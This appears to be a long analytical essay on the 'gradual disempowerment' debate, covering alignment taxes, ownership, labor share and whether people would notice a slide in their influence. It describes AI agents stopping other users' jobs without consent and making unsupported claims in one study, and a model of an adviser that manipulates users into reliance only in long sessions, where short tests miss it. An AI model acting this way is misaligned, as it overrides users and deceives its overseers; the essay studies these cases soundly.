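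He also relies on Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that if people have AI systems as capable as anyone else's, they can copy whatever strategy a rival would use to gain influence, so their share of influence should stay roughly the same. Christiano allows for exceptions. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the future, while people control 99% and spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI then has about 10% of the influence, since it spends 1 unit against 9.9. But this is a one-time loss that doesn't keep growing.

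Greenblatt conceded that everyone might seek power in ways that damage everyone else, until people had almost nothing left and something nonhuman had the rest. But he saw no plausible way for this to happen if alignment were solved, and he didn't think the paper described one.

### Whose AI it is

Kulveit replied that companies and governments, rather than individuals, mostly develop and deploy AI, so AI systems will mostly be aligned to them. These organizations tend to preserve themselves, and he thinks they serve people much less than they seem to. In a world full of obedient AI, then, organizations would get what they want. He also asked whether Greenblatt thought current AI systems were aligned to individual humans at all. His own impression was that nobody seriously aims for that.

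He imagined an AI that is honest and follows its rules but leaves the user no better off. When the user asks for help, it politely confirms that society is on a path to gradual disempowerment and that escaping it would take a massive reform of government. It then says it can't advise on anything that might destabilize the government, because doing so would be illegal and government-aligned systems are monitoring it, and offers mental health advice instead.

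Another of the paper's authors described a scenario in which a government deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want its instructions to put world peace first and others want domestic interests first, so the instructions become a muddled mixture of both. Rival factions keep trying to edit them. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalized.

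Greenblatt agreed that it would be dangerous to align every AI literally to an organization's mission, even a charity's. But he doesn't expect the people who run organizations to do this, because they would be giving away their own power. He expects them to insist on AI systems that are at least honest with them. In his view, if a few organizations did slip out of human control, the courts could deal with them, or at worst those organizations would take only some of the world's resources.

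This is a good answer for people in charge. Most people are not the principal of any important AI system, so the obedience of those systems does not directly help them. They would need a capable AI of their own, and enough money or legal power for its advice to be useful. Greenblatt accepted that much of his case depends on this, and said it would be a crux if people were unlikely to get good AI representatives.

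### Obedience without wisdom

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was undecided. He partly agreed with Greenblatt but also suspected that there is a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't supply the wisdom they lack.

He reasons that people want conflicting things. A manager may want the company to be safe in twenty years and also want to avoid an argument this week. When a choice has one good consequence and one bad one, the AI can change what the manager "prefers" by making either more vivid. If it helps the manager avoid the argument, it has still done what the manager wanted, even if the company later collapses. So we can't infer from a terrible outcome that the AI disobeyed somebody. Byrnes thinks Christiano makes roughly that inference in his more hopeful argument.

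Developers could instead build AI that gives more weight to the preferences people would endorse on reflection. Byrnes points out that the wisdom would then come from the developers, and people who aren't yet wise would still decide which AI to build and how to use it. Someone's reflective preferences are also hard to identify, and an AI that sets out to change its users' minds is no longer quite under their control, so its makers would have to get it right the first time. Kulveit raises a related worry that he calls the self-unalignment problem. If a person's values contradict each other, an AI that refines them could arrive at almost any values. He adds that existing AI systems already do this often, sometimes with surprisingly sane results.

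Another commenter argued that the loss would be limited, because only people who ignored good advice would lose influence. If only 1% listened, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold, but it would not keep falling. Many people would still call the loss of 99% of humanity's influence a catastrophe. Byrnes objected that solving some problems requires nearly everyone to be sensible. Early in a pandemic, for example, half of a government's officials might ask their AI how to allow testing while the other half ask how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassment, and testing may well stay illegal.

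### Three meanings of "aligned"

Whether alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment depends on what people mean by alignment. They could mean either of Kulveit's two standards or a third that falls between them.

The least demanding standard of alignment, that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, rules out systems that secretly plan a takeover. But meeting it would barely reduce the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, as the invented country illustrates.

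A more demanding standard requires the AI to serve one person's considered interests, meaning what that person would want after learning the consequences and thinking them over. Greenblatt's argument is strongest under this standard. An adviser with no reason to flatter the board members in the invented country would have told them years in advance where things were going. Still, a voter's AI could only have reported, correctly, that moving the electricity would drive companies abroad. And an AI that serves a billionaire's considered interests may help to disempower everyone else, which would be power concentration. Kulveit called the idea of an AI that is both wise and single-single aligned "incoherent", perhaps because, as Byrnes argues, the wisdom has to come from somewhere other than the person the AI obeys.

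Finally, "aligned" might mean that an AI serves humanity. Such an AI would not knowingly help to disempower people, so if every powerful system met this standard, gradual disempowerment could hardly happen except by mistake. But people would have to choose to build and buy such systems. If a freight company's AI turned down profitable contracts because they were bad for the public, the company would lose business to a rival whose AI accepted them.

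The most demanding kind of alignment would therefore protect people only if nearly everybody used it, or if using it cost very little.

### A cost that recurs and a cost that people pay once

Krueger uses a simple model to illustrate how keeping people in charge can put a group at a disadvantage. Two groups, each made up of people and AI systems, compete, and both start with people in charge. The people in group A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in group B ask for the same thing, on condition that they are sure to stay in charge. Whichever group is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that A survives but its people are no longer in power, even though no AI has disobeyed anyone.

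Greenblatt asked why only one group could survive. He preferred to ask how much power B would lose relative to A, and whether it would go on losing it. Suppose the two groups start with equal resources and grow at continuous rates a and b. After t years,

B's share = 1 / (1 + e^((a − b)t)).

If A grows at 30% a year and caution slows B to 27%, the exponent after 50 years is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, and B's share is about 18%. If B instead loses 10% of its resources at the start and then grows as fast as A, its share is 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, and stays there. The last column of the table shows a third case, in which the gap in growth rates starts at three percentage points and halves every five years.

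| Years | B's share with a permanent gap | B's share after a one-time 10% loss | B's share with a fading gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| 10 | 43% | 47% | 46% |
| 25 | 32% | 47% | 45% |
| 50 | 18% | 47% | 45% |
| 100 | 5% | 47% | 45% |

For the first three and a half years, B would do better with the permanent gap than with the one-time loss. After that it would do worse, and the difference would keep growing. Even a one-time loss of 90% would leave B with about 9%, and B would take 77 years to fall that low with the three-point gap.

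B keeps getting richer in this model. After 50 years of growth at 27%, it has about 700,000 times the resources it started with, but it has lost influence relative to A. No economy is likely to grow at such rates for half a century, but the result depends only on the gap between the two growth rates multiplied by how long it lasts. If AI made both groups grow ten times as fast, at 300% and 270%, B's share would fall to 18% in five years.

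This is why a main point of dispute is whether the alignment tax is permanent or one-time. Greenblatt said he thought Krueger was assuming a perpetual tax, while he himself thinks a one-time tax "gets you somewhere". In his example, two AI companies are in a winner-take-all race and alignment isn't yet solved. The more careful company is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and it spends one month on safety. It therefore wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of one third. If the month's work has a 50% chance of success, the company has a one in six chance of winning with aligned AI, compared with one in two if alignment were already solved and no delay were needed. Greenblatt accepts that this is a serious loss, but after this one delay, the company's AI systems help to keep their successors aligned. He also thinks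 that when the careful company loses, the problem is ordinary misalignment at its rival.

Krueger expects the choice to recur. An obedient AI might tell its owner that it can build a successor that will make the owner win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the owner might accept. If each generation of AI brought the same offer, with independent odds, an owner who always accepted would have less than an even chance of still having aligned AI after seven generations, while one who always refused would fall further behind each time. Krueger also expects good evidence of alignment to remain extremely expensive, even if the AI is in fact aligned. Trusting a system without that evidence would be irresponsible, but people who do so will get ahead.

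Some costs of keeping people around look more temporary. A commenter compared a company that spends $10,000 a month on ten AI workers with one that spends half of that on five AI workers and half on one human. Investors would choose the first. Greenblatt didn't deny that people might all lose their jobs, but said that feeding humanity costs only about 1% of world output and would cost a smaller share of a larger economy. The commenter replied that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take closer to 100% of today's output. That share would shrink too, because at 30% continuous growth the economy would be 20 times as large after ten years, and today's output would be 5% of it. As a share of output, the cost of supporting people therefore resembles the fading gap in the table.

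Waiting for people's decisions may remain a disadvantage, because AI systems will probably get faster and people won't. Greenblatt can avoid most of this disadvantage by letting owners keep the profits but give up the decisions. He can't avoid the burden of checking this way, because the owner of a company run by AI needs some reason to believe that its systems will keep handing over the profits. That burden may fade if AI systems become good at checking each other. Neither Greenblatt nor Krueger offered a measurement of either effect. The model also leaves out government. A law that made A take the same precautions as B would close the gap, if the groups could agree on one and enforce it.

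### Experiments with one agent per person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) bears on parts of this dispute by testing what happens when several people who share a resource each have an AI agent. It compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator agent that served all the users. The study covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, usually with 20 runs of each scenario per arrangement, and used up to five leading AI models.

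In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs, and each told an agent how important their own jobs were. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Larger teams often stalled, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

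The coordinator did better in the other settings too. When programmers had to merge their work before a deadline, Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value and the coordinator achieved 92%. In a fully booked clinic, Opus 5 teams both found urgent patients a timely appointment and rebooked the patients they displaced in 70.5% of cases, while the coordinator did so in 84.3%. In group bookings and food orders, the coordinator honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams.

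So giving everyone an agent that works for them doesn't guarantee a good result for the group, even when the users' wishes leave room for compromise. This is some evidence against the hope that aligned AI systems will sort out their users' conflicts. But many of the failures look like clumsiness. In the group orders, an agent often placed the order before reading a message another agent had already sent. Adding three instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams' score from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's, and more capable agents might not need those instructions.

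It is also unclear how well aligned these agents were to their users. In the group orders, Opus 5 agents made unsupported claims about people in 58% of team runs, according to an AI judge whose labels Paliskara and colleagues did not check against human labels. A group can also get a good result without people having influence over it. In the computing scenarios, some models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The coordinator is also an awkward model for a society, because a single AI that allocates everything might be efficient and still leave people with no say.

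The experiments test whether a group of agents can handle a shared problem, which is a small part of what Greenblatt and Kulveit disagree about. They don't include years of competition, and none of the users can lose their livelihood or their vote.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues come closer to Kulveit's concern with organizations. They simulated consulting and software firms staffed by AI agents and found that the firms were more effective than single agents but less aligned. Agents that had each gone through alignment training could still carry out unethical or illegal tasks together. If such firms are also more effective in real markets, competition would favor them. The study supports Kulveit's view that we can't judge an organization by inspecting its AI systems one at a time, though a simulation doesn't show how owners, customers and courts would respond to such a firm.

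### Advice that people like

Greenblatt's argument depends on AI advisers telling people things they may not want to hear. *Who's in Charge?* gives some evidence about how people use AI advice now. Its researchers, two of whom co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on personal values.

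Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They consider these lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never tell the AI.

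The ratings are more relevant to Byrnes's argument. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret. People seem to like bad guidance unless they notice that it is bad.

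The team also tested a preference model, which developers use during training to score an AI's answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and picked the one the model scored highest. These picks were about as disempowering as the answers overall. Although the model was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, it did little to discourage or encourage disempowering ones.

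Problem conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected changes in the AI, in its users, or in which users leave ratings. They studied only one company's assistant and could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. More fundamentally, they measured whether people think and act in line with their own values, not whether they have influence. A government could still ignore letters from well-informed citizens who write every one themselves. The team notes that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of what they measured.

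Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks what an adviser would do if its reward were its user's approval. In this mathematical model, the user follows the AI's advice some fraction of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The fraction, written ε, changes from round to round:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the AI's message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The AI can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that does. Users who rely on the AI more also approve of its answers more, so building reliance is an investment.

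In Oberman's worked example, reliance doesn't fade. When the AI sends a reliance-building message, it loses 0.1 units of approval now and, starting from no reliance, raises ε by 0.01. It then gains 0.01 extra units in every later round, and it discounts each round by 5% relative to the one before. The extra approval adds up to about 0.097 over 14 later rounds, less than the 0.1 lost, and about 0.102 over 15. The AI's best strategy is therefore to answer honestly throughout a 15-round session but to start building reliance in a 16-round session, so a tester who tried only short sessions would miss the problem.

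The exact numbers depend on the chosen settings, so there is no reason to expect a real assistant to change at the sixteenth message. More generally, the same AI with the same reward can give good advice in short sessions and manipulate the user over a long relationship. If its developer wanted users' approval, the AI would meet the least demanding standard of alignment while failing to serve the user's considered interests. Greenblatt could fairly reply that he assumed a better adviser than this.

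Oberman also proves that two safeguards address different problems. Capping the AI's influence at a fixed level limits how much control the user loses from then on, but may leave the AI with a reason to build the user's reliance up to the cap. Wiping the AI's memory often enough removes that reason, but doesn't limit how far a trusting user follows the AI within one session. Neither safeguard undoes the effects of advice the user has already taken.

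The model covers one person and one adviser, and Oberman describes its guarantee as "per-relationship, not systemic". In a whole society, legislators and regulators would have to set the cap and keep it in place, and they would be taking advice from AI systems too.

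## Whether some people would keep power

Even if AI took away most people's influence, some people might keep theirs. If shareholders could still redirect the economy and heads of government could still redirect the state, the outcome would be power concentration. A forecaster who defines that risk broadly has already counted this outcome. Gradual disempowerment adds a new outcome only if shareholders and heads of government lose control as well.

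Davidson thinks there are few futures in which everyone loses power, because people would still own the capital, pay for the culture and hold the offices. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who commented under the paper's announcement, reached a similar conclusion. Kulveit and his co-authors answer that people can own a company, choose what to watch or hold an office without being in control.

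### Who gets the income when wages stop

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson considers three possibilities. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to its owners. If they do earn wages, competition between copies should push those wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy. For example, if an AI system costs $2 an hour to run on rented computers and customers pay $3 an hour for its work, someone will run more copies to pocket the difference until the price falls close to $2. The systems then have nothing left to save, and their earnings go to whoever owns the computers. Finally, if AI wages stayed well above running costs, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

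One commenter objected that by this reasoning no corporation could grow, because competition would leave it with nothing after expenses. In practice some corporations earn a surplus, reinvest it and gain a lasting advantage from their size, and AI systems might do the same. The commenter also expected machine income to be as hard to tax as corporate income, because a group of AI systems could merge into one legal organization and record its own consumption as business investment. Davidson granted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall quite to running costs, though he expected them to come close. He found the point about disguised consumption interesting.

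None of this explains why AI systems would own anything. Davidson sees no competitive reason for it, since an owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still keep the money. Roger assumes that no powerful society will give AI systems strong property rights before people are fairly confident that those systems share human values. He also assumes that AI won't lie egregiously and that there will be no ruinous world war. One of the paper's authors agreed with him about property rights in law but not in practice, and expected that assumption to break down before the other two. Another commenter pointed out that AI systems could direct money without legal rights by acting through a person who lends them a bank account and a legal identity.

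### What ownership depends on

Kulveit's main reply is that property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them. Davidson asked why they would depend on the state more than they do today. Duvenaud, answering on Kulveit's behalf, said that losing your savings is less dangerous if you can still earn a wage. After full automation, everyone who lives on investments would be in the position of a pensioner today, who may starve if the pension stops.

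Davidson suggested a partial safeguard. The state could tax AI, give everyone a lump sum, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly interest. Their income then wouldn't depend on the government deciding each year to redistribute money. This protects people against a neglectful government, but a hostile one could still seize the accounts. If it did, the people running the government would hold power, so Kulveit's point about property mainly shows how power could move from owners to officials.

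The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel share Duvenaud's concern about who can legally invest in the leading private AI companies. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they note that an ordinary American retirement account couldn't buy into xAI directly, while the sultan of Oman could. A stock market listing removes this barrier, but by then early investors may have collected much of the growth. Such barriers don't reduce the power of the people who can already invest.

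Kulveit's remaining argument applies to insiders too. He points out that Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from organizations that have collected customs for the Crown since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. The office still carries his title, but he no longer decides what it collects or where the money goes. AI-run companies might similarly earn profits in their shareholders' names without the shareholders controlling how the money is made or spent.

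Roger doubts that shareholders would end up like the king. They already know little about what their companies do, yet they get their returns, and people are happy to buy shares on those terms. He thinks shareholders could probably spend the profits on art, or on filling the world with happy lizards, if they wanted to. So the comparison with the tax office holds only if the companies also stop paying out profits or the shareholders can no longer choose how to spend them.

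### The landowners' example

Kulveit recommends Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which tries to supply this step. It starts with Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the beginning of the Industrial Revolution. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries without a violent revolution.

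Millidge gives several reasons. The most profitable capital changed from land to factories and railways, which landowners understood poorly. Most of the growth went to new firms, and owning a share of every existing company doesn't give an investor a share of companies founded later. Managers also know far more about a business than its investors do, and this gap would widen if the managers were AI systems that think faster than people. Millidge suggests that people could pass the practical point of no return while they still legally owned nearly everything.

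He adds an argument from arithmetic. Suppose people own all the capital at first, but in each round of growth 1% of what they own ends up with AI systems. After n rounds,

human share = 0.99ⁿ,

which is about half after 69 rounds and 1% after 458. Millidge thinks that established owners have probably captured less than half of the value in past booms. If they lost half of their share each round, they would be below 1% in seven rounds.

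Taxes change this result. If a government moves a fraction s of AI-owned capital back to people in each round, the human share stops falling at s / (s + 0.01), where the two flows balance. With s at 5%, people keep about 83% indefinitely. A steady leak therefore needn't reduce the human share to almost nothing if people control a government that can find and tax the capital.

A more basic weakness of the example is that the aristocrats lost out to other people, industrialists who could own factories. AI systems can build up fortunes only if somebody lets them. Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build independent AI agents when companies could build ones that follow instructions. He expects independent agents to come from mistakes, hostile people, or businesses slowly allowing more autonomy.

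A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that the aristocracy was never a single class with one interest. This helps Millidge's case more than it hurts it. A landowner who bought railway shares could stay rich while landowners as a group declined, so he had little reason to defend the group. Someone who gets richer by giving AI systems a stake in a business may have equally little reason to defend humanity's share.

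### Economic work on full automation

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make inequality grow without limit, and the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to eventually control whole galaxies. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is importing capital and know-how to make their underused workers more productive. If AI also made the world very stable, or let the rich control their wealth after death, the shocks that used to break up old fortunes might stop. They conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

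The Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a different forecast. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was when AI took over all the work. That could be just after a burst of inequality has created the first trillionaires.

Economists dispute how much of this follows. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, lists several questions that the debate tends to conflate, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, and who ends up bearing the burden of a tax. If AI hardware wears out quickly, for example, its owners must spend much of their income replacing it and accumulate wealth more slowly. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated key assumptions,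 some of them absurd.

Both forecasts assume that people own the capital and that it keeps working for them, so they can't be evidence that Davidson is right about ownership. They describe in detail what happens if he is right, and in that case a forecaster should worry a great deal about power concentration.

### The falling labor share

The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to capital as profits, dividends, rent and interest, as Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) explains. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that American workers' combined income has dropped below half of the national total for the first time since 1929.

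Kulveit and colleagues write that labor's share of US GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. The two figures measure different things, so the ten-point gap between them does not show that workers have lost ten points.

| Measure | What counts as labor income | Divided by | US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Employees' pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | GDP | About 60% |
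| Employee compensation | Employees' pay and benefits only | Gross domestic income | Below 50% (reported in December 2026) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Employees' pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Output of nonfarm businesses | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) |

GDP and gross domestic income measure the same total, one by what a country produces and the other by what it earns, so the difference between them matters little. The treatment of self-employed people matters more. Employee compensation doesn't include the earnings of a plumber who runs her own business. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes an estimate for self-employed people but leaves out government, where pay makes up most of the measured output.

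Comparing figures from one series is safer. The bureau's measure was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and has since fallen by almost 11 points, so the paper's description of the labor share as "remarkably stable" looks doubtful. The Wall Street Journal's Greg Ip put employee compensation's share at 51% in the first quarter of 2026, according to WSWS's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026). It is now below 50%, so it seems to have dropped by roughly a point within the year, though data revisions may explain some of that.

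AI isn't an obvious cause of the longer decline in the labor share, part of which happened in the 2000s. In Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the fall since the pandemic followed a similar pattern to earlier ones. One of them told S&P Global (2026) that the share seems to be falling in all industries. GDN Online attributes the decline over decades to causes such as weaker unions and the move of factory jobs overseas, and mentions automation and possibly AI only as more recent influences.

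Even a much faster fall in workers' share of income, clearly caused by AI, would fit both accounts. Davidson expects income to move from workers to the people who own capital, and so far it has gone to corporate profits and to high-income households that own shares. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose economic weight first and owners to lose control later, so the two accounts predict the same figures until that second stage begins.

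To tell the accounts apart, we would need to know how much capital income people still direct. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from both labor and capital, along with how much AI systems spend unsupervised and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make. Household spending, which they put at around 70% of US GDP, would be another useful measure. It could stay high without wages if people lived on dividends or government payments. If it fell along with wages, the economy would be producing less for people, although that could also happen if income went to a few rich owners who saved most of it.

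### Being fed and having a say

Greenblatt's estimate that feeding all of humanity costs about 1% of GDP is a good reason to doubt that people would starve in a rich economy that some humans still controlled. According to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, American billionaires could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 with 1% of their wealth once that wealth had doubled 16 times, which would take eight years if it doubled every six months. Davidson thinks it would be very cheap to support everyone now alive and up to eight children each, though later generations would need stricter limits.

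But being fed doesn't give people any influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". Greenblatt argued that some people would stay in control and could cheaply keep everyone else alive, not that everyone else would have influence. He didn't think a typical person should find this reassuring. A commenter summed up his position as most humans losing control and some keeping it, which is a description of power concentration.

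The low cost of supporting people also doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. A commenter on Davidson's post suggested that so many ideologies could favor replacing humanity that any given oligarch or government would probably prefer one of them to supporting people as they are now. For example, a government might make everyone live as a computer simulation to save money. Greenblatt's figure is therefore a reason to lower estimates of absolute disempowerment, particularly from scarcity, but not of relative disempowerment.

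### Who decides what people want

Culture could lead even the most powerful people to give up control willingly. Davidson expects human buyers to prevent this, but as Kulveit replied, culture also shapes what buyers want. For example, many people in the West consider individual freedom central to a good life, but Kulveit and colleagues note that many earlier cultures would have found this idea wrong or incomprehensible. If AI systems made most of the culture that people grow up with, people might freely choose what those systems had taught them to want.

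Great wealth may not protect people from adopting ideas that harm them. Kulveit gives the example of Elon Musk, the world's richest person, who he thinks often holds ideas that are bad for his own well-being. Davidson answered that such ideas have generally reduced Musk's influence, which fits Davidson's view that people don't copy those who are visibly doing badly. This reluctance to copy works as a check on harms that show up quickly in one person's life, but it would be less effective against a belief that makes its holders richer while reducing humanity's share of control.

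A commenter compared the situation with eighteenth-century France, where the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because he was far wittier than any writer who flattered aristocrats. With AI, wit would no longer be scarce. Even if groups that favor human control paid for 1% of AI-made content and groups that favor AI control paid for 99%, both might produce work that is about as engaging as anything can be, and people could pick the side they found more appealing. The commenter also thought that Voltaire won partly because he was right, and hoped that AI systems would persuade people to give up power only if that was the better choice.

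This is a good answer to the fear that AI systems would win by volume. It is weaker against Kulveit's point about preferences, because people who grew up hearing 99 arguments for AI control for every one against it might not find the human side more appealing.

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile character that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, which ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' AI systems could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early case of culture that survives because machines can easily reproduce it. But human demand and ownership still had their usual effects. Sydney became famous because people were fascinated by it, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behavior.

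Krueger worries most about people coming to believe that they should hand as much power as possible to AI as quickly as possible. Companies that profit from this belief would promote it and grow richer as it spread. Davidson asked why the links between money and culture wouldn't keep things good, given that things start out good. Wealthy people would pay for a culture that values human control, and that culture would protect their wealth. The links themselves don't favor either keeping human control or handing it to AI.

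### Kings and presidents

Kulveit argues that formal power need not remain real power, using the example of the British government, which does many things in the name of a king who decides almost none of them. Every act of Parliament still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Presidents and ministers might similarly keep signing what AI systems draft for them long after they have lost any practical ability to refuse.

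One reply was that kings lost their power through violence and the threat of it. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. His son got the throne back on stricter terms, and when James II tried to defy Parliament, he lost the throne to a king who accepted further limits. The American colonies then broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. When Parliament later asked British monarchs to give up their remaining powers, they knew that refusing might lose them the throne or their lives. By analogy, AI systems would violently take over some countries and the rest would surrender, which is much closer to an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

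Another commenter thought that kings also lost power because their job had changed. A medieval king was above the lords in name but ruled only as long as they allowed it, and they kept him because he could settle their disputes without much bloodshed. Once kings had gathered the power they had long claimed to have, that reason for keeping them was gone. Offices may lose their purpose gradually in this way, but revolt and the threat of it explain more of what happened in Britain and France. In both countries the king's power also went to other people, so the example shows that a ruler can keep the title and lose control, but not that humans can lose control altogether.

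Kulveit's better argument concerns whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they serve the American state as an institution, he expects officials to end up rubber-stamping decisions and no human to hold real power. If they serve particular people, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which he expects the state and its citizens to fight. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee their loss of power and change the systems' goals. He also asked why systems loyal to the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, which include protecting its people.

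Whether officials could change those goals depends on the kind of government. A dictator can give the AI systems new orders. In a republic, the constitutional rules meant to stop a president from taking personal control of the government's AI systems also make those systems harder to correct, because a correction may need the agreement of a legislature, several agencies and the courts. A forecaster should therefore expect mostly power concentration where one person can give the orders, and assign more of the risk of total disempowerment to countries where many people have to agree.

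## Whether people would notice and reverse it

A correction that needs many people's agreement may still come in time. How often it would do so largely decides how much gradual disempowerment adds to anyone's total, because a slide that people reliably stop adds almost nothing, however new its mechanism is. Let a be the probability that such a slide begins outside the older routes, n the chance that people notice it in time, and v the chance that they reverse it once they have noticed. The probability that it ends in catastrophe is then

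N = a × (1 − n × v).

Suppose a forecaster puts a at 20%, n at 80% and v at 50%, which makes N 12%. If people were certain to notice, N would fall only to 10%. If they still noticed 80% of the time but reversed 90% of what they noticed, N would fall to 5.6%. For N to fall to 1.5%, the figure Davidson's guess implied for the earlier forecaster, n and v would each have to be at least 92.5%.

One reversal may also not be enough, since the pressure to automate would remain. A society with a 95% chance of keeping control in each decade has only about a 60% chance of keeping it for a century.

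### The case for responding later

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that takeovers and coups are urgent because it may be too late to respond by the time the danger is obvious, and powerful AI systems or people will be fighting any response. He thinks gradual disempowerment gives more warning. People will understand it much better once it has begun and will have more powerful AI to help them deal with it, so he suggests leaving most of the work until then.

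He also expects leaders to be able to agree, because the United States and China matter most, there are only a few large AI companies, and governments can regulate them. If alignment is solved, leaders will have truthful AI to warn them and help them reach a deal. Even in the worst case, he thinks, leaders could sit in a bunker while their AI delegates competed ferociously for them, and collect the resources later.

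His other reason is that leaders deal with each other again and again. Suppose the leaders of two blocs decide every year whether to keep people in charge or hand decisions to AI for an advantage. With invented payoffs, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both hand over. If only one hands over, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, handing over pays better whatever the other side does. Over many years, each leader can threaten to hand over for good if the other ever does. If a leader values each year at δ times the year before, holding back pays when

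3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ),

which works out as δ ≥ 0.5. A leader who cares at least half as much about next year as about this one should hold back, and most leaders probably do.

The result depends on each side quickly seeing what the other has done. If a handover could stay hidden for five years, the condition would become δ⁵ ≥ 0.5, so δ would have to be at least 0.87. If a few years' lead let one bloc dominate the other permanently, the other could not punish it later, so the threat of punishment would not deter it.

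### Why leaders might fail to agree

Davidson tried to argue the other side and found a reason why cheating might stay hidden. Before one country's AI could trust another's, it would have to inspect all of the other's code and training data for anything faked or concealed. Each country would refuse such an inspection, fearing that the other's AI, which is also unverified, would pass on its secrets. A binding commitment might also mean giving AI systems full military power to enforce it, which people would have good reason to avoid.

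In the same exercise, the few dozen leaders become hundreds of senior lab staff, officials and company owners. Some of them regard the other side as wicked and so refuse deals that would benefit everyone, as happens in long wars. They also expect to stay alive and comfortable, so they have less to gain personally from acting than people facing a takeover.

Krueger added that cooperation produces a gain, but there is no clearly correct way to split it. A bloc with 60% of the world's computing power might want to freeze everyone's share, while its rival insists on equal shares. Both would prefer either deal to none, but they could spend years haggling while their companies went on automating.

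Leaders may also care too little about the distant future. The leader in Krueger's earlier example, who accepts a hundred years of power and then gives way to an AI, has a low δ over the period that matters. Davidson considered a milder bargain, in which a group gains 5% in relative status over 20 years but accepts a 1% higher chance of doom afterwards. He expects most people to refuse, because they will expect very long lives and become more cautious once an excellent life is guaranteed.

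That is a good answer for people who see the handover as a loss. It hardly applies to people who have come to believe that AI ought to be in charge, because they could have excellent information about the whole process and still see nothing to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may give states unprecedented influence over culture and behavior just as people are losing their economic power, which could make it harder for citizens to organize against either change.

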